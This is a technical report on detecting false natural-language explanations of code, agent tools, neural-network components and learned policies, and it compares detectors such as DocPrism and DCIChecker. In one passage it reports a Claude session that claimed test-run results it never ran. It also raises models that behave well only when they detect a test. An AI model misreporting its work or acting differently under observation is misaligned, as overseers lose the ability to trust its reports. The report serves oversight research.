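# Detecting when natural-language explanations of learned policies contradict their actual logic

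## What counts as a contradiction between an explanation and what it explains

A natural-language explanation of an AI system describes in ordinary prose what the system, or some part of it, does. It may describe a software tool that the system calls, a single unit inside a neural network, the network's internal state at one moment, or the whole rule a robot uses to choose its next move. This report calls the thing being described the *artifact*. An explanation is false if the artifact does something other than what a reader of the explanation would expect. A *detector* is an automatic method for flagging explanations that are likely to be false. Software engineers have long worked on detectors for comments and documentation that don't match the code. The problem is harder for trained models, because nobody can tell what a model does just by looking inside it.

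### Who writes explanations and who relies on them

Developers write some of these explanations by hand, but AI systems now write many of them. AI agents draft software documentation, and *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for such documentation, reports an audit of 1,267 submissions, 6.1% of which contained an invented interface, command, guarantee or similar detail. Language models also often write the explanations of neural networks' internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that OpenAI researchers automated the labeling of individual neurons in the language model GPT-2 in 2023.

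The readers are often AI systems too. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting language models to tools, a server supplies each tool's name, input format and prose description. A model working as an agent uses these to choose its tools, without seeing the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol has no built-in way to verify the descriptions.

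Safety audits also use explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, describes an audit in which an investigator built on Claude read transcripts of the model's behavior alongside AI-generated explanations of its internal states. Claude then grouped the investigator's findings into patterns before people reviewed them.

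An overseer cannot check every explanation by hand. Šekrst and Geld estimate that a production model has millions of internal features. Anthropic's system for generating explanations writes hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every internal state it reads, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). People are also poor at spotting false explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 participants to mark factual errors and illogical reasoning in explanations of a simulated agent's moves. Their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. The study was small and its participants were university students, but the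 task was a simple grid game, far easier to follow than the workings of a large model.

### Policies, neurons, activations and features

A *policy* is a rule, usually learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In Zhang and colleagues' game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims across a grid of twenty rooms. The policy takes in the positions of the agents and of any rubble and victims found so far, and outputs a move. In one sample explanation, the engineer prioritizes removing rubble and moves south because that brings it closer to a room with rubble.

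Many policies are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, called *neurons*, that pass numbers to one another. An explanation of a neuron usually names the inputs that make it respond strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the toy example of a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the right explanation is "pet".

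An *activation* is the set of numbers a model computes internally for a given input; for one neuron, it is the single number that measures how strongly the neuron responds. Anthropic's explanations of internal states describe activations. In one session from the *System Card*, Claude rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported the results of test runs, although it could not run code. The explanation generated from its activations at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

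A single neuron usually helps represent many concepts, which makes it hard to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that works around this by learning a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. An *SAE feature* is one of those directions, and it often responds to one recognizable concept. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods for inspecting its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the directions make sense to people, so a person or a model has to label each feature afterward by looking at the inputs it responds to most and guessing what they share. Neurons and features are both *components*, parts inside a trained model.

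### A definition from tool servers

The sharpest definition of a false explanation comes from Shi and colleagues' study of MCP tools, published in June 2026. They treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C), where D is everything the language model can see (name, input format, description) and C is the code. Φ_claim stands for the functionality that D claims or implies, and Φ_act for the functionality that the code actually provides. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the corresponding sets of effects on the surroundings, disclosed and actual. A description-code inconsistency exists when

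Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A description contradicts a tool if the tool's function differs from what a reader would expect, or if running the tool has effects that the description doesn't disclose. Any difference in function counts, but a warning about an effect that never occurs does not.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatched functionality into four subtypes and undeclared side effects into three, and illustrate them all with variations on one file-search tool. Each subtype has a counterpart in explanations of a policy, such as a rescue robot's.

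| Subtype | Relation | File-search tool | Rescue robot's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | "Search local files by name"; the code also searches cloud storage | "Explores unvisited rooms"; the robot also clears rubble |
| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | "Search local and cloud files by name"; the code searches only local files | "Explores rooms and clears rubble"; the robot only explores |
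| Misclaimed functionality | No overlap | "Search local files by name"; the code deletes the file | "Clears rubble as it finds it"; the robot walks a fixed route and ignores rubble |
| Ambiguous functionality | No single Φ_claim | "Process local files"; the code searches by name | "Acts to support the mission"; almost any behavior would fit |
| Side effect: resource use | Costly effect outside Ψ_claim | The code first indexes the whole disk | The robot clears rubble but tours the whole building first, draining its battery |
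| Side effect: state change | Lasting change outside Ψ_claim | The code opens the folder's permissions to every user | The robot pushes the rubble into a corridor that the medic needs |
| Side effect: data leak | Outward data flow outside Ψ_claim | The code uploads the search query to a remote server | The robot sends images of victims to an outside server |

In practice, explanations sometimes describe a policy that the agent isn't following. Zhang and colleagues programmed one version of their agents to follow a fixed route and ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms, then had GPT-4 explain the moves. GPT-4 identified the strategy 5% of the time when given only samples of the agents' past behavior, and never when given no information about their behavior. It defaulted to explaining the moves as attempts to rescue victims, the expected goal in a rescue game.

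The definition is harder to apply to policies. A tool's functionality is roughly a list of things it can do, but a policy maps situations to actions, so an explanation can be wrong about when the policy takes an action as well as what the action is. Explanations of the pet neuron can be wrong in a similar way, since "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. An explanation that is too narrow leaves situations undeclared, and one that is too broad overclaims them, just as an explanation of a tool can do with capabilities.

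The four subtypes also fail to cover partial overlap. Suppose a robot clears rubble near victims and near stairs, but according to its explanation it clears rubble near victims and near doors. The general definition covers this case because the claimed and actual functionality differ, but none of the subtypes fits because the two overlap and neither contains the other. Partial overlap is probably the usual case for policies, since a one-sentence summary of a learned rule tends to get some situations right, miss others and wrongly include a few.

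### Contradiction, omission and vagueness

Shi and colleagues' definition groups together three faults that a detector has to treat differently. A *contradiction* is a claim that the artifact's behavior shows to be false, as with overclaimed and misclaimed functionality. An *omission* is behavior that the explanation leaves out, as with undeclared functionality and undeclared side effects. A *vague* explanation makes no claim specific enough to test.

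One counterexample is enough to show that an explanation contradicts the policy. Identifying an omission takes more judgment, because almost every explanation leaves something out and the detector needs a standard for what should have been included. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation for AI agents, cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 5,334 parameters with usage rules in nine software libraries. For 86.2% of these parameters, the rule appeared only in the code. A detector that flagged every missing rule would therefore flag ordinary documentation.

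One answer is not to count omissions as contradictions. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents a detector for code documentation, classes over-promises and direct mismatches as incorrectness, and under-promises as incompleteness. The detector checks only for incorrectness, on the grounds that it is likely to indicate an error in the documentation or the code.

That priority suits a programmer looking for bugs better than it suits an overseer. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that answers the question correctly but also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool's description contains nothing false, but it leaves out these other actions, which a user would want to know about. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), another study of MCP servers, lists missing side effects among the frequent omissions. A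 workable rule for both tools and policies is to count an omission as a contradiction when knowing about the missing behavior would change what a reader predicts or permits.

An omission can amount to a contradiction if it leads the reader to infer something false. The description "Search local files by name" does not strictly rule out a cloud search, but a reader may fairly take "local" to mean "only local". Shi and colleagues count what a description implies as well as what it states. Anyone building a detector for policies has to decide whether to do the same. If a robot's policy is explained as "explores unvisited rooms" and the robot also clears rubble, its behavior contradicts the explanation only if the detector counts the implication that the robot does nothing else.

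A detector that looks only for contradictions will miss vague explanations, because hardly anything a robot does could contradict "acts to support the mission". Vague explanations were also the hardest subtype for Shi and colleagues' detector, which caught 26 of 40 constructed examples, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other subtype. It would be a mistake to call these explanations false, but they need rewriting until they are specific enough for a robot's behavior to contradict them.

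### Readable code and unreadable weights

The pair T = (D, C) is useful only if somebody can derive Φ_act from C. When C is code, they can do this by reading it, because the code is the tool's logic, written in a language that programmers and language models both understand. A reader can usually trace a disputed claim to particular lines. Reading has limits, for instance when a tool calls a remote service whose code outsiders can't see, but even then the logic exists somewhere as text.

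A neural network also has a complete specification: its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how each layer transforms its input. But the weights contain no line such as "if there is rubble, clear it", so an overseer has to infer the logic. They can run the policy and record what it does, or they can record its internal activations or alter them and watch the output. Checking an explanation then means comparing it with a sample of evidence. A single counterexample refutes "always clears rubble", but a sample without one doesn't establish the claim, because the policy may leave rubble in place in a situation that wasn't tested.

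Some methods train a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. Zhang and colleagues distill the policy into a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the situation, and have a language model describe the relevant branch in words. A detector could compare that description with the tree, much as it would compare a comment with code. This would show only whether the explanation matches the tree, which may differ from the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to represent the policy's actual decision process.

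### Predicting behavior and naming the mechanism

An explanation is true of behavior if it correctly predicts what the artifact does, and true of the mechanism if it names the process that produces that behavior. An explanation can easily meet one condition without the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of the fixed-route agents' moves, it predicted the next move more than half the time but never gave the right reason for it. It could predict the moves because the agents paced north and south and could not leave the grid.

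In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioral from mechanistic faithfulness in driving policies that write out their reasoning before they steer. Reasoning is behaviorally faithful if it fits the scene, its steps are consistent with each other, and the planned path matches it. An examiner can judge all of this from the record alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the reasoning cause the action, so if someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the written reasoning, the planned path has to turn right. Foutter and colleagues show that a mechanistically faithful policy will pass every behavioral check, provided the checks are perfect. The reverse does not hold, because a policy can write consistent reasoning without using it to compute its steering.

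Labels for a model's components raise the same issue, because a label may predict when a feature responds and still be wrong about what the feature contributes to the model's output. Šekrst and Geld's example of a proper test is a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong about the feature's role, the swap should not have produced that answer. Even this test was partly indirect, because the features belonged to a second model trained to imitate Haiku, although the answer came from Haiku itself.

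Claims within a single generated explanation can differ in how easily they can be checked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed Anthropic's technique for putting activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they warn of *confabulation*, meaning specific, plausible claims that nothing in the artifact or its input supports. One explanation, generated from Claude's activations while it was completing a couplet about a carrot, quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch that error by rereading the prompt. The same explanation also pointed to a plan to end the couplet on "rabbit", which the prompt can neither confirm nor refute.

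Researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation must be. Zhang and colleagues hold that it need only be faithful enough to be useful, as when people ascribe motives to a pet and plan around them. Šekrst and Geld want a check that does not depend on the explanation, especially when safety decisions rely on that explanation. Much of this disagreement arises because people use explanations for different purposes. Someone sharing a corridor with a rescue robot needs to know its next move. But an auditor who wonders whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test needs to know the mechanism behind its behavior, because predictions that hold during the test may fail afterward.

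### Measures of a detector

Researchers usually report a detector's mistakes with a few standard measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged explanations that are false, and it depends heavily on how common false explanations are. *Recall* is the share of false explanations that the detector flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detector's accuracy on false explanations (the positives) and its accuracy on true ones (the negatives), so a detector that never flags anything scores 50%.

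Precision and recall are also used to evaluate descriptions of single neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of the neuron's strongly activating inputs that fit the description, and precision as the share of inputs fitting the description that strongly activate the neuron. In their set of six animal pictures, the description "animal" has perfect recall for a neuron that responds to pets but a precision of 0.5, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

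## Comparing a description with readable code

A detector can check a description of code by comparing it with the code itself, without running anything. The method therefore also works on programs that are slow or dangerous to execute, and one machine can check thousands of functions in a day. Most of the research concerns *code-comment inconsistency*, which is disagreement between code and the comments or documentation that describe it.

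### From fixed rules to trained classifiers

Lin Tan and colleagues' 2007 tool, iComment, avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting English by looking for only a few kinds of sentence. According to *DocPrism*, it searched the comments in C and C++ programs for imperative words such as "should" and "must", and then for words such as "lock" and "acquire". This limited it to rules about function calls and about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If code broke such a rule, either the code had a bug or the comment was wrong. The tool's precision was 0.61.

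Other developers wrote heuristics for other predictable mismatches, such as a comment that names a parameter the function doesn't have. Rong, Yu and colleagues note in *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model* that such rules need no training data but often miss mismatches in meaning, because nobody can write a rule for every case.

A classifier trained on labeled examples can in principle catch any kind of mismatch, but it needs many examples. In 2021 Panthaplackel and colleagues took their labels from version histories instead of labeling by hand. They collected 40,688 cases in which a developer had changed a Java method, and paired the old comment with the new code. They labeled a pair inconsistent if the developer had also changed the comment, assuming that the old comment had become false, and consistent if the developer had left the comment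 unchanged.

Rong and colleagues used this dataset to fine-tune CodeLLaMA, an open language model for code, into a detector called C4RLLaMA. Given a single version of a method and its comment, C4RLLaMA reached an F1 of 89.0%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-4 without this training. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only when both are high.

### CCISolver and the problem of noisy labels

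Developers edit comments for many reasons, most of them unrelated to whether the comment is false. One of the "inconsistent" training examples that Rong and colleagues print differs from its corrected version only in the spelling of "either" and "JSONArray". In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) checked 600 of the dataset's "inconsistent" labels by hand and judged 274 (45.67%) wrong. In 219 of those, the developer had only added or removed detail. The others involved typos, capitalization or rewording.

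Zhong and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, CCIBench. They removed duplicates and wrote rules to discard trivial edits. One rule drops a case if the developer changed a single word by fewer than four characters and the original word doesn't appear in the old code. Without that second condition, the rule would also discard real corrections to variable names. Rules can't identify which added details correct an error, so the researchers gave the remaining cases to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They kept a case only if at least two models labeled the old comment inconsistent with the new code. The finished dataset has 22,360 items.

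This cleaning removes comments that the original dataset wrongly labeled inconsistent, but it doesn't find comments that developers should have updated and didn't, which the dataset labels consistent. The labels also now depend partly on what three language models classify as inconsistent, although two annotators verified a test subset of 300 items.

The detector in CCISolver is a fairly small neural network that turns the comment, the code and the edit into vectors and classifies the combination. After each round of training, GPT-4o writes new examples similar to a sample of those the network got wrong, and the network trains on these too. Ten rounds raised F1 from 86.6% to 89.54%. A separate language model rewrites the comments that the detector flags.

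The 89.54% comes from a test set of 2,130 items, with a precision of 89.84% and a recall of 89.25%. The test is easier than most real checking in two ways. First, the detector sees the code both before and after the edit, whereas someone auditing finished software often has only the current version. Second, half of the test items are inconsistent. If one comment in ten were false in a codebase, only about half of the flags from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

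A more serious doubt applies to all detectors trained on this kind of data, because the inconsistent pairs are artificial. Each joins an old comment to new code that the developer published with a different comment. *DocPrism* reports that when its developers ran C4RLLaMA on 500 Java functions with their actual documentation, it flagged all of them. In a hand-checked sample its precision was 0.08, compared with 0.83 on the artificial pairs. CCISolver's detector was trained on the same kind of pairs, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on actual documentation.

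### High-level wording and DocPrism

Language models without special training also flag far too much. In DocPrism's tests of standard prompts for finding inconsistencies in 1,991 functions, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90–97% of the functions, depending on the programming language and the prompt, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%.

Many of these flags pointed to details that the documentation left out. In one C++ function, for example, the code moves to the start of a list before it fetches an item, and the documentation doesn't mention this. The observation is correct, but a programmer who calls the function doesn't need this detail. Documentation normally omits such details, so a model that flags them will flag almost every function.

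Telling the model to ignore omissions hardly helps. In a test on 52 Python functions, the model still flagged 98% of them when the prompt defined the kinds of inconsistency and told it not to report omissions. DocPrism instead has the model report omissions separately, then discards them. In the first step, *local categorization*, the model fills in a form by summarizing the documentation and the code and then answering yes-or-no questions. These ask whether the documentation describes something the code doesn't implement, whether the code correctly implements what the documentation describes, and whether some of the code is undocumented. Where an answer reveals a problem, the model quotes the relevant fragments and explains. Each question contains its own definition, so the model doesn't have to keep track of a set of categories while it writes. In the second step, *external filtering*,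 an ordinary program deletes everything the model wrote under the question about undocumented code.

The form of the model's answer matters as much as the filter. When the model instead labeled each of its findings with a category and the program deleted the omissions, the flag rate was still 39–48%, partly because the model had labeled some omissions as mismatches. With the full method, the flag rate was 14% and precision was 0.71, compared with a precision of 0.12 under the simplest prompt. But only about six of the 52 functions were actually inconsistent, so this test provides little evidence of how many errors DocPrism misses.

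The larger run covered all 1,991 functions, from 20 popular open-source projects in four programming languages. DocPrism flagged 337, and the researchers confirmed an error in 211 of those, for a precision of 0.63. The confirmed errors, in either the documentation or the code, affect about 11% of the functions. The true share is probably higher, since nobody checked the functions that DocPrism passed. In one confirmed case, the documentation of a TypeScript function says it returns the highest index plus one, but the code returns the index itself. A reader can see that the two disagree but can't tell which the developer intended.

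About a third of the mistaken findings arose because the model had no access to the code of the functions being called. For example, one function's documentation says that it prints bug information. The function gets that information by calling another function named "info", and the model flagged the pair because it couldn't determine what "info" returned.

### How the question changes the verdict

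Part of the over-flagging comes from the request, because a model asked to find faults tends to find them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this with more than 700 programming tasks, each paired with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models answered only yes or no under one prompt, added an explanation under the second, and under the third also proposed a fix for any code they rejected.

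On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to offer a fix as well. The share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 3.7% to nearly zero. So the longer prompts made GPT-4o stricter but no better at telling correct code from buggy code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct solutions rose much less, from 58.5% to 62.3%, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to explain itself. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, and their percentages may well be different.

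In 48.2% of its explanations for these false rejections, the model claimed the code had a logical error, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model invented a requirement. An overseer who reads a detector's explanation should therefore look for a concrete counterexample, because a detector can fluently describe an error in code that is correct.

Other kinds of judgment show similar effects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that apply written safety rules. Listing the conditions for a "safe" verdict before those for an "unsafe" one pushed three of the models toward "safe", although the shift was barely significant for two of them. In *FramingQA* (2026), models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on whether the question named the right answer or a wrong one.

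Better wording can reduce the bias. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports improvements from two redesigned prompts, one of which adds a reflection phase. But any single question is biased toward finding either a match or a contradiction, and whoever runs the detector may not know which.

### DCIChecker and two-sided questioning

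Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, their detector for tool descriptions, to handle both the unseen functions and the slanted question. It must also report some omissions that DocPrism deletes, such as undeclared uploads.

DCIChecker first assembles a *code bundle* for each tool. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It skips routine libraries, such as those for mathematics or dates. It separately lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored credentials, with any arguments that are fixed in the code. A web address in that list can show where a tool sends data. Three levels seem to be enough for most tools, since only 4.7% of the calls at the three-level limit led to further code in the same project.

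A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads the description and the bundle twice. The *direct* prompt casts it as a specialist in finding consistent pairs and asks whether this pair is consistent. The *reverse* prompt casts it as a specialist in finding inconsistent pairs and asks whether this pair is inconsistent. Each time, the model gives its reasons and a label, which includes the subtype of any inconsistency. If the two labels match exactly, DCIChecker accepts them. If not, it sends the model an *arbitration* prompt that contains both sets of reasons and tells the model to examine the code and description for itself before weighing them.

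Shi and colleagues tested each part on 400 real tools, which two of the researchers labeled by hand, and on 560 pairs they constructed from 280 consistent ones.

| Prompts used | Precision, real tools | Recall, real tools | Precision, constructed pairs | Recall, constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.9% | 47.2% | 99.2% | 91.8% |
| Reverse only | 78.8% | 100% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
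| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 93.9% |

On the same real tools, the same model missed more than half of the inconsistencies with the direct prompt and none with the reverse prompt. However, the reverse prompt also led it to flag about a quarter of the consistent tools. Using both prompts with arbitration kept nearly all the recall of the reverse prompt and the precision of the direct one. The gap in recall was much smaller on the constructed pairs, probably because inconsistencies created on purpose are easier to see.

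The 97.5% recall is too high, though. The 400 real tools consisted of 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and five of those it had passed were inconsistent. In the full collection, it passed about 15,000 tools. If 2.5% of those were also inconsistent, it missed nearly 380, and its recall would be closer to 83%, although five cases are too few for a precise estimate. The sampling also favors DCIChecker over MCPDiff, an earlier detector that Shi and colleagues reimplemented and that detected 90 of the same 197 inconsistent tools.

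Arbitration does not remove framing altogether either. The arbitrator is the same model, and it must decide whether the alleged inconsistency is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick", which is itself a slanted question. On the constructed pairs, the reverse prompt alone caught 278 of the 280 inconsistencies and the full procedure caught 263, so the arbitrator must have dismissed at least 15 correct findings. The initial verdicts also disagreed on 38% of the real tools, which then went to arbitration. Those disagreements may be as useful to an overseer as the final verdicts, because they show which descriptions a person should read.

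### Help from program analysis

The code bundle makes modest use of program analysis, in which conventional software works out facts about code without guessing. Some detectors rely on it more. RustC4, as *DocPrism* describes it, uses a language model only to turn sentences into constraints, such as the range an integer must lie in. A conventional analyzer extracts the constraints that the code enforces, and the tool compares the two sets. RustC4 and MPChecker, which handles rules involving several parameters in Python libraries, both have precision above 0.95. Like iComment, each is limited to particular kinds of claim in a particular language.

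SmartComment is less restricted. It checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. According to *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis*, program analysis first gathers the relevant comments and code. The language model then looks for inconsistencies through an exchange modeled on one between a code reviewer and a developer. Finally, program analysis tests each suspected inconsistency by generating a variant of the program and analyzing how it differs from the original. SmartComment found 203 valid inconsistencies in 1,000 real contracts, with a precision of 79.9%. Adding the program analysis raised F1 from 58.7% to 81.3% without changing the language model.

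### How often tool descriptions are wrong

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found 1,907 (9.93%) inconsistent. Of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description to check, 11.20% were inconsistent. About a third of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases, so when one tool fails, it makes sense to check the others on the same server.

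Overclaiming was the most common fault, at 35.4% of cases. One trading tool is described as asking the user for explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submits the order straight away. Another is described as converting a "local PDF file", but its code uploads the file to an outside service. An agent that reads only the descriptions has no reason to avoid either tool.

DCIChecker's 11.20% is close to DocPrism's 11%, but the two figures measure different things. DocPrism's figure includes only errors that a person confirmed, and it excludes omissions. DCIChecker's figure includes undeclared behavior and is based on the detector's own classifications.

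*From Docs to Descriptions* catalogs faulty tool descriptions more broadly, sorting the faults into 18 categories. It found parameters with the wrong meaning on 3,449 of 10,831 servers and missing descriptions of return values on 3,093. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) also study these defects in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, and note that a model relies on a tool's description to pass the right arguments.

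The wording of a tool's description strongly affects whether a model chooses it. When several servers offered the same function, *From Docs to Descriptions* found that models picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A developer could presumably get the same advantage with a clear and complete description that claims functions the tool doesn't have, which is a reason to check descriptions before agents see them.

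### Programs, decision trees and model internals

Agent tools are already code, so these detectors apply to them directly. The detectors should also apply to a policy written as a program, or to a small decision tree, which amounts to a short program. For a rescue robot's tree, the bundle would contain the branches and the meaning of each input variable. A detector could then compare the description "clears rubble near victims" with the branches that end in clearing rubble.

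Comparing a description with a learned policy's code would be difficult for two reasons. Many practical programs of this kind call a neural network for perception, so a line such as "if there is a victim in view" depends on a component that nobody can read. DocPrism had the same problem with "info", but here a deeper bundle won't solve it. Side effects are also harder to find. DCIChecker can list sensitive operations because known library functions send data or delete files, but whether a robot's ordinary "push" command blocks the medic's corridor depends on the building, which isn't in the program.

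Checking an explanation of a model's internals requires a substitute for the code. An explanation of a single activation can be partly checked against the text the model was processing, but this can reveal only invented details about the prompt, not false claims about what the model is planning. For a neuron or a feature, the natural substitute is a record of inputs and how strongly the component responded to each. A language model could compare a label with that record, and it would be sensible to ask it separately whether the label fits and which inputs the label fails to explain.

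A record of a component's behavior on example inputs is only a sample, so it is much weaker evidence than code. A code bundle can also be incomplete, but the name of a missing function usually appears in the code that calls it, so readers know where to look next, whereas they can't tell from a list of examples which inputs are missing.

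## Checking descriptions when the code or model changes

A description that was true when a developer wrote it can become false when somebody changes the code without updating the text. This is called *drift*. A detector can check for drift when the change is made, by comparing the existing description with the old and new versions. If the description was true before, the detector only needs to check the effects of the change, which is usually small compared with the whole program.

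### How often descriptions go stale

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (2019), Wen, Nagy and colleagues examined 3.3 million commits in 1,500 Java projects and extracted 1.3 billion small edits. For each kind of edit, such as a change to a loop or a return statement, they counted how often the developer also added, changed or deleted a comment in the same method. They used only methods with a single kind of edit, so they could tell what prompted the comment change. These counts don't directly measure how often comments become wrong, because many edits leave the comment true.

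Wen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues of three projects, in which between 23% and 52% of comment changes resulted from code changes. In 97% of those cases, the developer changed the comment in the same revision as the code. So developers who don't update a comment immediately seem to rarely update it later.

Outdated descriptions are easiest to count when they mention code by name. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched the introductory pages and wikis of more than 3,000 GitHub projects. Their program flags a name that is still on the page but has disappeared from the code since someone last edited the page. Among the most popular projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference at the time of the study. Of the 800 popular projects whose full history they analyzed,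 82.3% had one at some point. The references that nobody had fixed were 4.7 years out of date on average.

These figures leave out pages that name the code correctly but describe its behavior wrongly, which is probably the more harmful kind of drift. They also include some false alarms. When Tan and colleagues reported 19 references to 15 Google projects, four projects agreed, four said the documentation was fine and seven didn't reply. In one false alarm, developers had removed an installation setting from the code, but some users still needed it. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), the same researchers present a version that scans the documentation whenever a developer proposes a change to the project (a pull request).

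Stale comments may also lead to bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) compared commits that introduced bugs in Apache projects, found by tracing bug fixes back to their source, with an equal number that didn't. GPT-3.5 then judged whether changes to the same methods in the previous seven days had left a comment out of date. Changes that did so were about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a bug, though the association was weaker over 14 days. This method improves on earlier work that treated every code change without a comment change as inconsistent.

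But the study doesn't establish that the outdated comments caused the bugs. A developer in a hurry may both fail to update a comment and write faulty code. This explanation fits the weaker association over 14 days at least as well, since an outdated comment is just as misleading after two weeks as after one.

### What the edit adds

For *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020) collected the 40,688 cases that Rong and colleagues later used to train C4RLLaMA. The paper distinguishes *post hoc* detection, where the detector sees only the current code and its comment, from *just-in-time* detection, where it also sees the code before the edit. In one example, a comment says that a method returns an array, and an edit makes it return a set instead, so comparing the two versions shows which word in the comment is now wrong.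 In another, an edit changes the type of a method's "key" argument, but the comment remains true because the key's purpose is the same.

Their detector marks each part of the edit as kept, inserted, deleted or replaced. One neural network reads the comment and another reads the marked edit. A further layer estimates how strongly each part of the edit bears on each word of the comment, and the detector then classifies the comment as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers built one version that reads the edit as a sequence of words, one that reads it as a tree of program syntax, and one that does both. They also built post hoc versions with the same structure that read only the new code, so any difference in performance comes from the edit. These are the F1 scores on 300 examples that they cleaned by hand:

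| How the network reads code | New code only | Marked edit | Marked edit and hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 63.0% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| Syntax tree | 65.0% | 81.4% | 86.4% |
| Both | 63.3% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Seeing the edit raised the networks' F1 by 16 to 20 points. Even a rule that flags a comment if it shares a word with the deleted code scored 74.7%, well above all three networks that saw only the new code. The networks were small, though. C4RLLaMA, a large language model, later reached 89.0% on cases from the same dataset without seeing the old code, so a larger model can make up for at least some of that missing information.

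The scores also depend on the kind of comment. On the full test set, the combined detector with hand-designed features scored 89.4% on comments about a method's arguments but only 68.1% on one-sentence summaries of what a method does, which are the closest thing in the dataset to an explanation of a policy. The score on hand-cleaned summaries was 89.5%, so wrong labels probably account for much of the gap, although there were only 100 of these summaries.

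Regenerating every description after every change, without first checking which ones are wrong, risks replacing a true description with a false one. Panthaplackel and colleagues tested an earlier model of theirs that almost always rewrites the comment, and it produced exactly the developer's wording in 25.9% of cases. Leaving every comment alone would have scored 50%, because half of the comments needed no change. Using the detector to decide which comments to rewrite raised the score to 62.3%. Current models write much better comments, but regenerating all of them still carries this risk.

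A more recent detector gets more out of the edit by separating what the developer removed from what they added. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, write S_old for the removed code, S_new for the added code and C for the comment. Let f(S, C) be 1 if the code S bears on the comment and 0 if it doesn't. The comment is then

- inconsistent if f(S_old, C) = 1 and f(S_new, C) = 0;
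- consistent if f(S_old, C) = 0 and f(S_new, C) = 0.

The formula treats a comment as stale if it fits the removed code but not the added code. If it fits neither, the edit didn't concern it. The formula doesn't cover edits where both the old and the new code are relevant to the comment, as with the new type of key, so the network has to learn those from examples. It takes the removed code, the added code, the comment and the full marked edit together as input. Training also moves its internal representations of the comment and the edit closer together when the two are consistent and further apart when they aren't.

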